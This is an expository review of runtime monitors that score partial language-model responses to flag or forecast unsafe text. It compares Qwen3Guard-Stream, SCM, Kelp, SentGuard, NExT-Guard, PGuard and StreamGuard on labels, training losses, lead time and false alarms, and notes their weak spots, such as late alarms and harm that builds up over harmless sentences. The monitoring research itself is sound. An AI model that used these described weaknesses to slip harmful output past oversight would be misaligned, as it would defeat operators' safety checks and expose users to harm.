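# Runtime monitors that forecast unsafe text before a language model writes it

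## What a monitor can predict while a response is being written

A runtime monitor is a program that estimates, while a language model is writing a response, whether the text is already unsafe or will become so. "Unsafe" usually includes instructions for violence, encouragement of self-harm, and abuse, though the definition varies between systems. An operator can use the estimate to stop the response, replace the rest of it with something harmless, or let it finish and send it to a human reviewer. Researchers have built many such monitors, some of which detect harmful text that has already appeared, while others predict whether it is likely to follow.

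### Tokens, prefixes and hidden states

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Eloquent* (2024), a paper on sending chatbot output over unstable networks, describes the usual sequence. The service splits the user's prompt into tokens, and the model processes all of them in parallel. The model then generates one new token, appends it to the text so far, and repeats until it produces a special token that marks the end. In a streaming service, each token goes to the user's screen as soon as the model generates it. The prefix is the prompt plus whatever part of the response has been generated so far.

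At every step the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding the program always takes the most probable token, so a given prefix has only one possible ending. Chat services commonly sample instead, drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prefix can lead to many endings. A prefix therefore determines whether the response will become unsafe under greedy decoding, but only the probability that it will under sampling. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, assume greedy decoding, which lets them treat generation as a deterministic path. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, sampled ten responses per prompt from each of three models and found that only a few percent fell into an endless repetition loop.

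Before a language model outputs probabilities for the next token, it passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in each of the models that De Negri and colleagues tested). Each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called a hidden state. Since the model uses these vectors to compute the next token, they may hold information about the upcoming text that the words so far do not show. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on hidden states to extract this information.

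Many safety classifiers are response-level guards, built to judge complete responses. As Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Judgment to Interference*, such a guard leaves the operator of a streaming service with two bad options. The operator can hold the text back until the guard has finished, which makes the user wait, or show it immediately and withdraw it later, when the user may have already read it. A common compromise is to run the guard repeatedly on the growing prefix. This wastes computation because the guard rereads the same text each time, and it tends to stop harmful responses late because a guard trained on complete responses judges fragments less well.

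A streaming guard gives a verdict on each new token or sentence. If it detects harm only once the harm is in the text, the user of a streaming interface may see the first unsafe words. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports this limit for its own monitor. The operator could prevent this by delaying the output by a few tokens. Otherwise, the monitor has to predict unsafe text before the model writes it.

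### Four things to predict

To train or test a monitor, researchers need a correct answer for each prefix. The literature contains four different definitions of that answer.

Under the most direct definition, a monitor predicts whether the prefix is already unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of guard models from Alibaba's Qwen Team, uses a language-model judge instructed to assess only the text it is given and not to guess what comes next. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) likewise estimates the probability that the response so far is unsafe. Once its rule flags a response as unsafe, later text cannot reverse the verdict.

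Under another definition, the monitor predicts whether the finished response will be unsafe, so every prefix gets the label of the completed text. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) predict this label from the hidden states after only the first generated token. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, object that such labels mark openings like "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response. They instead sample several continuations of each prefix, called rollouts, and have a judge score each completed response. The mean of these scores is the prefix's future-risk score. Their example is the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must", which contains no instructions yet but whose likely continuations are mostly harmful.

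Karnik and Bansal ask whether the generation will pass through an unsafe state at some point. They define a safety margin ℓ that is positive for a safe state and zero or negative for an unsafe one, and take its lowest value over the rest of the path:

V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_τ), for all τ from t to the end of the response T,

where z_t is the hidden state at token t. If V is zero or below, the path enters unsafe territory somewhere ahead. Since V depends on tokens that do not exist yet, the monitor has to learn an estimate of it from past responses. A learned function of this kind, from a current state to an estimate of what will happen later, is a value function.

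Under the last and narrowest definition, the monitor predicts whether the onset, the point where the response first counts as unsafe, lies within the next H tokens. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for dialogue with implicit harm, trains one of its components on this label. The label at position t is 1 when 0 ≤ o − t ≤ H, where o is the position of the onset, and 0 otherwise.

An invented example shows how much the four differ. A user asks for help with sleeplessness, and the model writes a response of 40 tokens. The first 14 give ordinary advice about light and caffeine. Tokens 15 to 24 discuss sleeping pills, and tokens 25 to 40 recommend a dangerous dose. Position t means the moment just after token t appears, and H is 8.

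| Target | Token 5 | Token 20 | Token 25 | Token 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prefix is unsafe now | no | no | yes | yes |
| The finished response will be unsafe | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The generation will pass through an unsafe state | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The onset lies within the next 8 tokens | no | yes | yes | no |

Even a perfect monitor for the "unsafe now" target gives no advance warning, because its earliest correct alarm comes at token 25, when the model has already written the first unsafe token. An alarm at token 20 would count as a mistake under this target but is correct under the other three.

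The "yes" at token 5 for the finished response looks odd, since five tokens about bedroom lighting could lead to many harmless answers. Averaging over rollouts addresses this. The future-risk score would be about 0.06 at token 5 if one of sixteen rollouts from there were unsafe, and 0.75 at token 20 if twelve of sixteen were.

The finished-response and unsafe-state targets have the same labels in the table, but they differ if the response recovers. Suppose tokens 33 to 40 retract the dose and tell the user to see a doctor, and the judge accepts the text from token 33 onward. The finished response is then safe, so the finished-response label is "no" at all four positions. The unsafe-state label is still "yes" at tokens 5, 20 and 25, but becomes "no" at 35 because the dangerous text comes before token 35. Under the rule in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a response cannot recover this way, so the two targets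 agree.

The narrow window's label switches off at token 26, one token after the onset, so a monitor that used only this label could stop flagging the response while the harm continues. De Negri and colleagues train their probes on a variant that switches on 256 tokens before the onset and stays on.

An onset at token 25 of 40 also makes forecasting easier than it is on most real data. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) observes that most unsafe responses become harmful near their start. If the onset is at token 2, a monitor can base an advance warning on only one token of the response.

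### Scores, alarms and lead time

A monitor outputs a score at each position, and the operator acts when the score crosses a chosen threshold. In most systems a higher score means more danger, but some score safety instead and act when the score falls below the threshold. The alarm is the first position at which the score crosses the threshold. Some systems add a condition, such as two flagged tokens in a row, to avoid alarms from isolated spikes.

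The onset is the position of the first token or sentence at which the response counts as unsafe. Lead time is the onset position minus the alarm position, in tokens. In the example, an alarm at token 20 has a lead time of 5 and an alarm at token 28 has a lead time of −3. (De Negri and colleagues subtract the other way round, so in their results a warning is negative.)

A false alarm is an alarm on a response that would have been safe if it had run to the end. Stopping a response hides how it would have ended, so researchers have to count false alarms on responses they allowed to finish. When responses are sampled, even a perfect forecaster will raise some false alarms. If three quarters of the continuations from a prefix are harmful, an alarm there is reasonable but will be false a quarter of the time. Lowering the threshold can only make alarms earlier and false alarms more frequent, so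 a lead time means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

### Who decides what counts as unsafe

Someone must decide which text is unsafe and where it becomes unsafe before any of these quantities can be defined. Human annotators are the obvious choice, but they find it hard to locate the exact point. The Qwen Team reports low agreement between annotators on individual tokens, so it asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence instead. It discarded the responses where they disagreed, which left 813 ordinary responses for its timing test.

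Most labels come from other models. Karnik and Bansal use a classifier for offensive language that its developers trained on about 58 million tweets. That classifier should detect insults, but there is little reason to expect it to flag a politely worded response about overdosing. Li and colleagues labelled their generated responses by majority vote of three moderation systems, then had a language model label each sentence. Wang and colleagues had three language models judge each complete response and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. This makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the test easier, since it removes borderline responses. Kavumba and colleagues score their rollouts with Qwen3Guard, so their forecaster learns that guard's policy, including its mistakes.

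De Negri and colleagues had human reviewers check a language-model judge's labels for repetition loops, not for harm. The reviewers confirmed 97% to 99% of the failures the judge identified, but in only 74% to 92% of those confirmed cases did they agree with where the judge said the failure began. Any measure of lead time depends on that starting point. It is probably no easier to locate for harm, which has less distinct boundaries than a loop.

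Some disagreement also comes from differences in policy, which better annotation would not remove. Qwen3Guard labels text "controversial" when reasonable policies differ on it, and an operator can count that text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a public set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. (F1 combines missed cases and wrongly flagged ones into a single figure, here out of 100.) On another set, from OpenAI, the same model scores 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode.

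Every accuracy, lead time and false-alarm rate in the literature reflects the errors of the judge used to measure it. If the judge misses some kind of harm, a monitor that correctly flags it is scored as raising false alarms, and a monitor that also misses it is not penalized.

### What the monitor can read

Monitors also differ in the input they need, which determines who can use them. A text monitor needs only the prompt and the response so far, so it works with any model, including one that a customer reaches through a company's interface and cannot inspect. It is usually another language model, which has to process every token the monitored model has already processed.

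Other monitors use the probabilities that the generating model assigned to its tokens, on the theory that unusual uncertainty about a token may signal a problem. The provider must expose these probabilities but need not reveal anything else about the model. Using them takes almost no extra computation, but they seem to be a weak signal. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared them with a separate verifier model for spotting wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With the permitted false-alarm rate near 30%, the verifier caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitoring token probabilities caught about half. Because the test used mathematical errors, the gap may be a different size for harmful text.

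Probes need the generating model's hidden states, so in practice the monitor's operator must run the model. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation of their own method, which does not work on models available only through an interface. Probes can add little delay because the model computes the hidden states anyway. In a test on 63 harmful prompts, *AERIC* added 2.34% to the average response time, while a streaming version of Qwen3Guard that reads text added 79.40%. This advantage depends on keeping the probe simple. De Negri and colleagues also built probes that modify the layers beneath them, and these require a second pass through part of the model.

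A probe is specific to the model whose hidden states it was trained on, so each new model requires new labelled data and new training. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by using attention maps, the internal weights that record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, in a form that transfers to models the monitor wasn't trained on. That removes the retraining, but the operator still needs access to the model's internals.

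These choices lead to four views of what a monitor should do: flag the moment text becomes unsafe, estimate the average harm of the likely continuations, detect a path that leads into an unsafe region, or recognise that harm will begin within a few tokens. Their proponents disagree about how early the warning comes, how many false alarms the monitor raises, and whether it beats simple baselines.

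## Flagging a response at the point where it becomes unsafe

The least ambitious runtime monitors flag the point where a response becomes unsafe, without predicting what follows. In an example from Li and colleagues, a response about poaching opens with the statement that it is illegal and damages local communities. The next sentence starts with "However" and introduces a step-by-step guide for people determined to do it anyway. The monitor would allow the opening and stop the guide. If the response had gone on to list the penalties for poaching instead, the monitor would not have flagged it.

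A boundary monitor flags text that exists, so an operator, auditor or user can read the passage and judge whether the monitor was right. Nobody can do that for a forecast that stopped a response, because the model never wrote the predicted text. A boundary monitor also doesn't flag a response for what it might have said. The opening about poaching can lead to harmless or harmful endings, and a forecaster that stops there suppresses both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* adds that language models sometimes produce harmful continuations whatever the prefix, so a high share of harmful continuations may reflect the models that wrote them more than the text so far.

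This view also fits the way people write safety policies. The policy that *HaloGuard 2.0* gives its guard classifies responses by things a reader could point to in the text. It counts refusals, caveats and academic or defensive discussion as safe, and practical help with harm as unsafe, even when the response refuses before complying.

### How Qwen3Guard-Stream learns the boundary

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming guard in Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family, is a separate language model available in sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. It has two small classifiers attached to its last layer, one for the user's prompt and one for the response. For each token of the response, the response classifier outputs a risk level (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. The hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so the guard needs to process each token only once.

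Training this classifier requires a label for every token, but most datasets label only whole responses. The Qwen Team converts one kind of label into the other automatically. For a response labelled unsafe or controversial, the procedure is:

1. For each token, take the prefix that ends there and have several language models write continuations of it.
2. Have the response-level version of Qwen3Guard judge each completed response. The prefix meets the first condition if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial. The team chose 85% because it matched human annotations well in a pilot.
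3. Show the prefix to a larger model, Qwen3-235B, and ask whether the text is unsafe as it stands, without predicting what comes next. The prefix meets the second condition if the answer is yes.
4. Take the first token whose prefix meets both conditions as the boundary. Give that token and all later ones the label of the whole response, and treat all earlier tokens as safe.

At run time, the guard flags a response at token i only if it has classified both token i and token i − 1 as unsafe or controversial. This rule delays the alarm by one token, so even a guard that recognised every boundary would have a lead time of −1.

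Annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 ordinary responses, and the guard's first flagged token fell inside that sentence in nearly 86.0% of cases. The flag can still come late in the sentence, after the harmful detail. Another 569 responses included the model's reasoning before its answer, and this reasoning is longer and less orderly. The guard detected unsafe content "within the first 128 tokens" in about 66.8% of these cases. Judging partial text reduces accuracy only slightly overall. On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version has an average F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for the response-level version of the same size.

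### Whether the boundary label already contains a forecast

The second step of the procedure is a forecast based on the share of continuations that a judge finds harmful. This share is essentially the future-risk score that Kavumba and colleagues train their monitor to predict. The Qwen Team converts it into a yes-or-no label using an 85% threshold. A token's label therefore depends partly on text that the response never contained.

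The judge in the third step limits the influence of this forecast. Both conditions must hold, so the label cannot switch to "unsafe" before the judge finds the existing text unsafe. For example, "To build a bomb, first you must" would probably meet the first condition but fail the second, so the label would stay "safe". The continuations can only delay the switch, when the judge objects to a prefix but more than 15% of the completed responses are safe. This should be rare when the prefix really is harmful, because every completed response includes it. In effect, the continuations guard against mistakes by the judge, and the final label describes the text already written.

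A guard trained on these labels may still fire early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose 300 responses whose unsafe passages were easy to locate and had annotators mark the first explicitly unsafe token in each. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the monitor by Li and colleagues both tended to fire before the marked token. This is compatible with the 86.0% hit rate because the two tests used different responses, and an alarm at the start of the right sentence counts as a hit in the test that produced that rate but as early in the *NExT-Guard* test.

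Fang and colleagues treat the early alarms as a fault and blame oversensitivity to keywords. An advocate of forecasting could call the same alarms a success, since these responses did become unsafe. To settle this, one would need to know how often the guards fire on the same keywords in responses that stay safe, which the 300 responses can't show.

### The Streaming Content Monitor

Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) on FineHarm, a dataset they built with 29,000 prompt-response pairs and a label on every token. About 12,800 of the responses are harmful. To find harmful words, they first tried comparing the probabilities that an uncensored and a safety-trained version of the same model assigned to each word, then tried asking a strong language model. They inspected the results and found that neither method produced reasonable labels.

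Li and colleagues settled on a labeling rule based on grammar. In every sentence that a language model had judged harmful, content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives count as harmful, while function words such as prepositions do not. "Kitchen" in a bomb recipe therefore counts as harmful. These labels switch on and off within a sentence, unlike the Qwen Team's, which mark a single boundary. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss subtler kinds of harm.

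SCM is a language model with a classifier that scores each token. During training it has a second classifier, which judges the whole response from the hidden state of the last token. The training loss combines three terms:

L = α·L_tok + (1 − α)·L_hol + β·L_logic

L_tok penalises errors on tokens and L_hol penalises errors on whole responses. The third term links the two:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol·c_tok)

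Here c_hol is the estimated probability that the response is harmful, and c_tok is the highest score of any token in it. If c_hol is 0.9 and c_tok is 0.2, the term is about 1.27. If c_tok rises to 0.9, the term falls to 0.09. This trains the monitor to give a high score to at least one token in any response it rates as harmful. When Li and colleagues removed the term, the 7-billion-parameter version caught 92.4% of harmful responses, down from 97.2%. They also hope that joint training will make each token's score roughly reflect what may follow, so that the monitor can anticipate some harm as well as detect it.

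At run time, SCM stops a response once it has counted k harmful tokens, which need not be adjacent. An operator can raise k to reduce false alarms, but SCM then misses more harmful responses. In the tests, raising k increased precision (the share of flagged responses that were harmful) from about 0.84 to 0.98 and reduced the share of harmful responses caught from 0.99 to 0.91.

Li and colleagues report that SCM reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses) above 0.95 after processing 18% of the tokens on average. Their comparisons show the value of training on partial text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on complete responses scored 92.75 out of 100 on complete responses but only 78.60 on growing prefixes, while SCM, at the same size, scored 97.45.

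The 18% figure is weaker evidence of forecasting than it sounds. It covers only harmful responses, and SCM has to read a harmless response to the end before clearing it. It is also measured from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 21 sentences and 416 words, so 18% is around 75 words, or nearly four sentences. Close to half of those sentences are harmful, and harmful words appear at a roughly even rate throughout. If harmful sentences fell at random, the first would typically be among the first two or three sentences. By this rough estimate, the average stop comes after the harm begins. About half of the stops come within the first 10% of the response, or two sentences, which is close to where the harm begins. SCM may recognise some responses before any harm appears, but it could produce the same average just by detecting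 harm soon after it appears.

SCM also performs worse on datasets other than its own. *PGuard* (2026), which presents a competing monitor from Alibaba, tests SCM on eight sets of responses. SCM's F1 on harmful responses was 0.973 on FineHarm, its own dataset, but 0.782 on average and 0.590 on XSTest, a set designed to expose exaggerated caution.

### Kelp and the benign start

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Kelp*, train a monitor without token labels. Kelp is a module of 20 million parameters that takes hidden states from an intermediate layer of the generating model and adds less than half a millisecond per token. Earlier monitors of this kind typically classified the latest hidden state on its own. Kelp keeps a running memory, which starts as a summary of the prompt and changes with each token:

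s′_t = (1 − z)·s_{t−1} + z·ŝ_t

The old memory is s_{t−1}. The monitor computes ŝ_t, a candidate for the new memory, from the latest hidden state and selected parts of the old memory. The gate z holds learned values between 0 and 1. Strong signs of risk should raise z so that the memory changes quickly, while ambiguous signs should leave the memory mostly intact. A simple classifier turns the memory into a risk score.

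Before scoring, Kelp moves the memory slightly further in the direction of its latest change:

s_t = s′_t + Δt·(s′_t − s_{t−1})

Δt is 1/2048 at run time, so this extrapolation enlarges each change by only about 0.05%. That seems too small to give early warning of rising risk, which is the purpose Li, Wu and colleagues describe.

The training loss assumes that a harmful response starts out benign and then turns harmful. It trains Kelp to score the first ten tokens of every response as benign and the last ten according to the label of the whole response. For the tokens in between, it penalises changes in the score from one token to the next, especially drops in the estimated harm. The easiest way to meet these requirements on a harmful response is a single rise from safe to unsafe. No label marks where the rise should occur, so Kelp has to infer this from patterns in the hidden states.

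This saves a great deal of annotation, but the assumption is wrong for a response that is harmful from its first sentence. The loss then trains Kelp to flag the response late. It also discourages Kelp from forecasting harm during the first ten tokens, even when the prompt and opening make the outcome fairly clear.

Li, Wu and colleagues tested Kelp by having ten open models, five of which also accept images, respond to prompts from four safety datasets, which produced 268,000 labelled pairs. They counted a response as flagged if any token crossed the threshold, as it would be in a live service. Kelp's average F1 was 15.61% higher than that of the best earlier method. Kelp evidently avoids many of the isolated spikes that cause harmless responses to be flagged, but F1 doesn't measure how early an alarm came.

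### Three designs from 2026

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *SentGuard* that single tokens carry too little meaning for a stable verdict. Their monitor, also called SentGuard, is a separate language model that checks the response at the end of each sentence or similar chunk, about ten tokens on average. They trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations, and cut many of the partial ones close to the first unsafe sentence. Across five test sets, it flagged an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point.

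Training SentGuard on partial conversations as well as full ones helped it catch many more unsafe responses early. On the WildGuardTest dataset, it caught 88.7% of unsafe responses within their first two sentences, but only 61.3% when Yu and colleagues trained it on full conversations alone. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 52.8%, with a similar rate of wrongly flagged safe responses (4.00%, against 4.49% for SentGuard). However, an early flag counts as a success under the two-sentence measure even if the response has not yet become unsafe.

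NExT-Guard needs no token labels and trains no new classifier. Fang and colleagues argue that the hidden states of a response-level guard already contain a risk signal at each token, even though the guard classifies the response only at the end. They extract these signals with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They run complete responses labeled safe or unsafe through the guard, record each feature's highest activation in each response, and select the 32 features that best separate the two groups. A weighted sum of those features gives the risk score for each new token.

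On three sets of responses, NExT-Guard's average F1 was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best competing streaming guard. That lead comes almost entirely from one set, SafeRLHF, and *PGuard* reports different results on sets with the same names:

| Response set | Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream in Fang and colleagues | Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream in *PGuard* | NExT-Guard in Fang and colleagues | NExT-Guard in *PGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
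| SafeRLHF | 61.7 | 93.0 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| BeaverTails | 84.2 | 85.1 | 81.2 | 76.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 81.1 | 82.7 | 82.9 | 77.9 |

The two papers report nearly the same scores for Qwen3Guard-Stream on BeaverTails and Aegis 2.0, but their SafeRLHF scores differ by more than 31 points, probably because they used different samples or labels under the same name. *PGuard* also covers five other sets. NExT-Guard scored 84.9 on one but only 54.6, 40.4 and 17.9 on three others, which lowered its average over all eight sets to 63.4. These results are inconclusive because the researchers who ran the test were promoting a rival system and had to set NExT-Guard's threshold themselves. They also list an ordinary chat model as its base, whereas Fang and colleagues used a safety guard. Still, the claim that NExT-Guard beats guards trained on token labels looks doubtful.

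PGuard combines hidden states from several layers of the generating model, using learned weights that can favour different layers at different tokens. It is trained on labels for passages, which are cheaper to annotate than tokens. Its main contribution is in engineering. PGuard runs inside SGLang, a program that serves a model to many users at once, where a badly timed transfer of risk scores can stall all active requests. It can update its memory at every token but compute a score only at every tenth. On a model with 122 billion parameters, it increased total response time by 0.82% to 2.26%.

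PGuard's best version has an average F1 of 0.860 on responses, against 0.830 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. The PGuard versions flagged 2.32% to 2.80% of responses in ordinary harmless traffic. *PGuard* reports that 86.3% of the unsafe responses it detected triggered an alarm within the first 10% of their length. This figure excludes the unsafe responses it missed and, like SCM's 18%, does not show whether the alarm came before the unsafe content began.

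### Expensive labels and late alarms

Boundary labels are expensive to make. Fang and colleagues add that they are subjective, because the harm in a word often depends on distant context, and that a change of policy requires new annotation and training. Labels on tokens also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, so labels made for one model may not line up with another model's tokens. This problem is minor because annotators can mark words or characters instead. FineHarm's labels, for example, apply to words first, and Li and colleagues then transfer them to tokens.

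Defenders can reply that people no longer need to mark every token. The Qwen Team uses rollouts and a judge instead, but with ten continuations per prefix, a 400-token response would require 4,000 generations. The grammar rule behind FineHarm takes much less computation but is cruder, and Kelp and NExT-Guard need labels only for whole responses. These shortcuts make the boundary's position less certain, which weakens the claim that anyone can check the verdict.

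The timing of the alarm is a more basic problem, because even a perfect boundary monitor reacts too late to keep the first unsafe token off the user's screen. Defenders delay the display to prevent this. SentGuard holds each chunk in a buffer until the guard clears it, while the model writes the next one. Each check takes 36 milliseconds, and at speeds up to 160 tokens per second the model needs at least 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens. Nearly all the checking therefore happens in the background and adds only 36 milliseconds to the whole response. The user also has to wait for the first chunk, which takes half a second at 20 tokens per second.

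A buffer works only if the guard can recognise the harm in the chunk where it begins. When a dangerous meaning builds up over several harmless sentences, the service will already have released the earlier ones. Stopping also leaves the user without an answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a test with CARE, a framework that discards the buffered text after an alarm and has the model try again. On mostly harmful prompts, a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five retries raised a small Qwen model's share of safe responses from 47.5% to 85.7%. The retries made users wait for an average of 70.1 extra tokens. An earlier warning could shorten that wait, as long as it did not trigger retries on responses that would have stayed safe.

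## Forecasting the average harm of likely continuations

Kavumba and colleagues argue that an operator who has to choose between stopping a response and letting it run needs to know where it is likely to lead. Their monitor therefore predicts the prefix's future-risk score, V*:

V*(x, y≤t) = E[J(x, y≤t, c)], with c drawn from q,

where x is the user's prompt, y≤t is the first t tokens of the response, and c is a continuation to the end. The judge J scores the completed response from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The distribution q gives the probability of each continuation, and E is the average weighted by those probabilities. If the judge only ever answers 0 or 1, V* is the probability that the completed response will be unsafe.

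A probability lets the operator weigh the risk of missing a harmful response against the risk of stopping a harmless one. If missing a harmful response is ten times as bad, letting the response run has an expected loss of 10·V* and stopping it has an expected loss of 1 − V*, so stopping is better once V* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. A boundary label can't support this calculation because it is "safe" for every prefix before the boundary, however likely harm is.

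The calculation compares only stopping now with never stopping, but an operator who buffers the output can also wait a few tokens before deciding. If the next sentence will show whether an answer about sleeping pills leads to ordinary advice or a dangerous dose, waiting has little downside and may avoid a false alarm. A high V* is a reason to stop at once only if catching the harm later would be difficult or have serious drawbacks.

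### Estimating the average from sixteen rollouts

Nobody can compute V* exactly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible continuations of just 100 tokens. Researchers instead average the judge's scores for M rollouts drawn from q:

v̂ = (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_M) / M

This is a Monte Carlo estimate (one based on random samples). Each score has expected value V*, so the mean does too. If the scores are 0 or 1, each has variance V*(1 − V*). Averaging M independent scores divides the variance by M, so the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is √(V*(1 − V*)/M).

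If 4 of 16 rollouts are unsafe, the estimate is 0.25, with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/16), or about 0.11. The true value could plausibly lie between 0.10 and 0.50. Halving the standard error would take 64 rollouts in total. The formula understates the error when all the rollouts agree. Sixteen safe rollouts give an estimate of 0 with a calculated error of 0, yet a prefix with a true risk of 0.17 would produce 16 safe rollouts about one time in twenty.

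*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise by comparing estimates from 16 rollouts with estimates from 128 for the same ten-token prefixes of Qwen3-8B responses. The two estimates typically differed by 0.07, and for 3.6% of the prefixes they fell on opposite sides of the threshold between safe and unsafe. The difference is smaller than 0.11 probably because most of these prefixes had a risk close to 0 or 1, where rollouts usually have the same outcome. A monitor trained on many such estimates can also be more accurate than any one of them, since the errors on similar prefixes tend to cancel.

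### How StreamGuard learns the forecast

Kavumba and colleagues, at the Japanese company SB Intuitions, trained StreamGuard, a monitor that reads only text, on these estimates. They took prompts and responses from four public datasets and cut the responses into prefixes. Four models (Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) each wrote four continuations of every prefix, sampled at temperature 0.7, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard judge, in strict mode, scored the sixteen completed responses, and the mean score became the training target for that prefix.

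Kavumba and colleagues made rollouts only for unsafe prompts, because the unsafe responses in these datasets all follow unsafe prompts. StreamGuard therefore had little chance to learn how a response to a harmless request can become unsafe.

The monitor is itself a language model, with a linear classifier that turns its last hidden state at each token into a score V between 0 and 1. The training loss at one position is the cross-entropy between this score and the target:

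L = −[v̂·log V + (1 − v̂)·log(1 − V)]

The target is called soft because it can take any value from 0 to 1. The loss is lowest when the monitor's score equals the target. For a target of 0.25, the loss is 0.56 at a score of 0.25, 0.69 at 0.5 and 0.79 at 0.05. At the last token, nothing is left to forecast, so the target is the dataset's own label for the complete response. At run time, StreamGuard flags a response after two consecutive scores above 0.5.

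Making these targets takes many rollouts. On long responses, Kavumba and colleagues made a target for each of the first 64 tokens and roughly every second token after that, which comes to about 3,700 rollouts for a 400-token response. They found that the monitor performed almost as well on every measure with a target at only about every eighth token, which would need about 800 rollouts.

The StreamGuard paper tests its monitor on the Qwen Team's 813 annotated responses. An alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence. The paper measures false alarms on the harmless responses in XSTest.

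| Result | StreamGuard, 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B, strict |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses flagged on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Unsafe responses flagged late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Unsafe responses missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Harmless XSTest responses flagged | 4.5% | 4.6% |

StreamGuard caught about 24 more of the 813 responses than Qwen3Guard-Stream, at almost the same false-alarm rate. Of the responses each monitor caught, StreamGuard caught 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 97.6%. An alarm counts as on time whether it comes before the unsafe sentence or at its last word, so StreamGuard may still have fired earlier. But its advantage in the table comes from missing fewer responses, which a better boundary detector could also achieve.

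### Early alarms against false alarms

Kavumba and colleagues also retrained StreamGuard on targets computed in other ways. In some versions they used the highest or lowest rollout score instead of the mean. In others they kept the mean but took all the rollouts from one model.

| How the target is made | On time | Missed | Harmless XSTest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, four models | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
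| Highest score, four models | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Lowest score, four models | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Mean, Llama 3 8B only | 93.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Mean, Qwen2.5 7B only | 85.9% | 7.8% | 4.4% |

Taking the highest score makes the target 1 if even one rollout is unsafe. If each of sixteen rollouts is unsafe with probability V*, the probability that at least one is unsafe is 1 − (1 − V*)^16, which exceeds 0.5 once V* is above about 4%. Taking the lowest score makes the target 1 only if all sixteen are unsafe, which has probability V*^16 and exceeds 0.5 only when V* is above about 96%. Because StreamGuard's alarm threshold stays at 0.5, changing the rule is roughly like moving the threshold on V* from 4% with the highest score to 50% with the mean and 96% with the lowest.

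As expected, earlier alarms come with more false ones. The on-time rate falls by 12.6 points and the false-alarm rate by 2.7, which is less than one might expect from such a large change in the threshold. This suggests that most of the prefixes in these tests lead to harm almost always or almost never, so the exact average matters in relatively few cases. The highest-score rule reduces performance more on other data. It lowered the average F1 on six sets of responses from 81.9 to 79.0, and the F1 on WildGuardTest from 77.8 to 71.2.

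### Whose continuations, and whose judge

The last two rows of the table show that V* depends on the model that writes the continuations. Rollouts from Llama 3 8B produced a monitor that raised alarms more readily than the one produced with rollouts from Qwen2.5 7B, and the gap in on-time alarms was nearly eight points. This is probably because the Qwen model more often gives a risky opening a safe ending.

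In the earlier example of 4 unsafe rollouts in 16, one of the four models might have written all the unsafe rollouts. The target would still be 0.25, but the risk would be close to 1 if the operator were serving that model and close to 0 if the operator were serving any of the other three. The standard-error calculation above doesn't capture this problem, and more rollouts from the same four models wouldn't fix it.

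Kavumba and colleagues treat the choice of rollout models as part of the design. They want models that don't continue every generic opening with harmful text, but also don't refuse so often that the rollouts hide the risk. Using a mixture of four models reduces the influence of any one model's habits. It also lets the guard monitor other models without new rollouts from each one. The targets are attached to pieces of text, so the team could reuse them to train guards with different tokenizers. A 1-billion-parameter guard built on Google's Gemma 3 flagged 92.3% of the unsafe responses on time and 5.2% of the harmless ones. However, the guard's forecasts are based on what those four models would have written rather than on the model it monitors.

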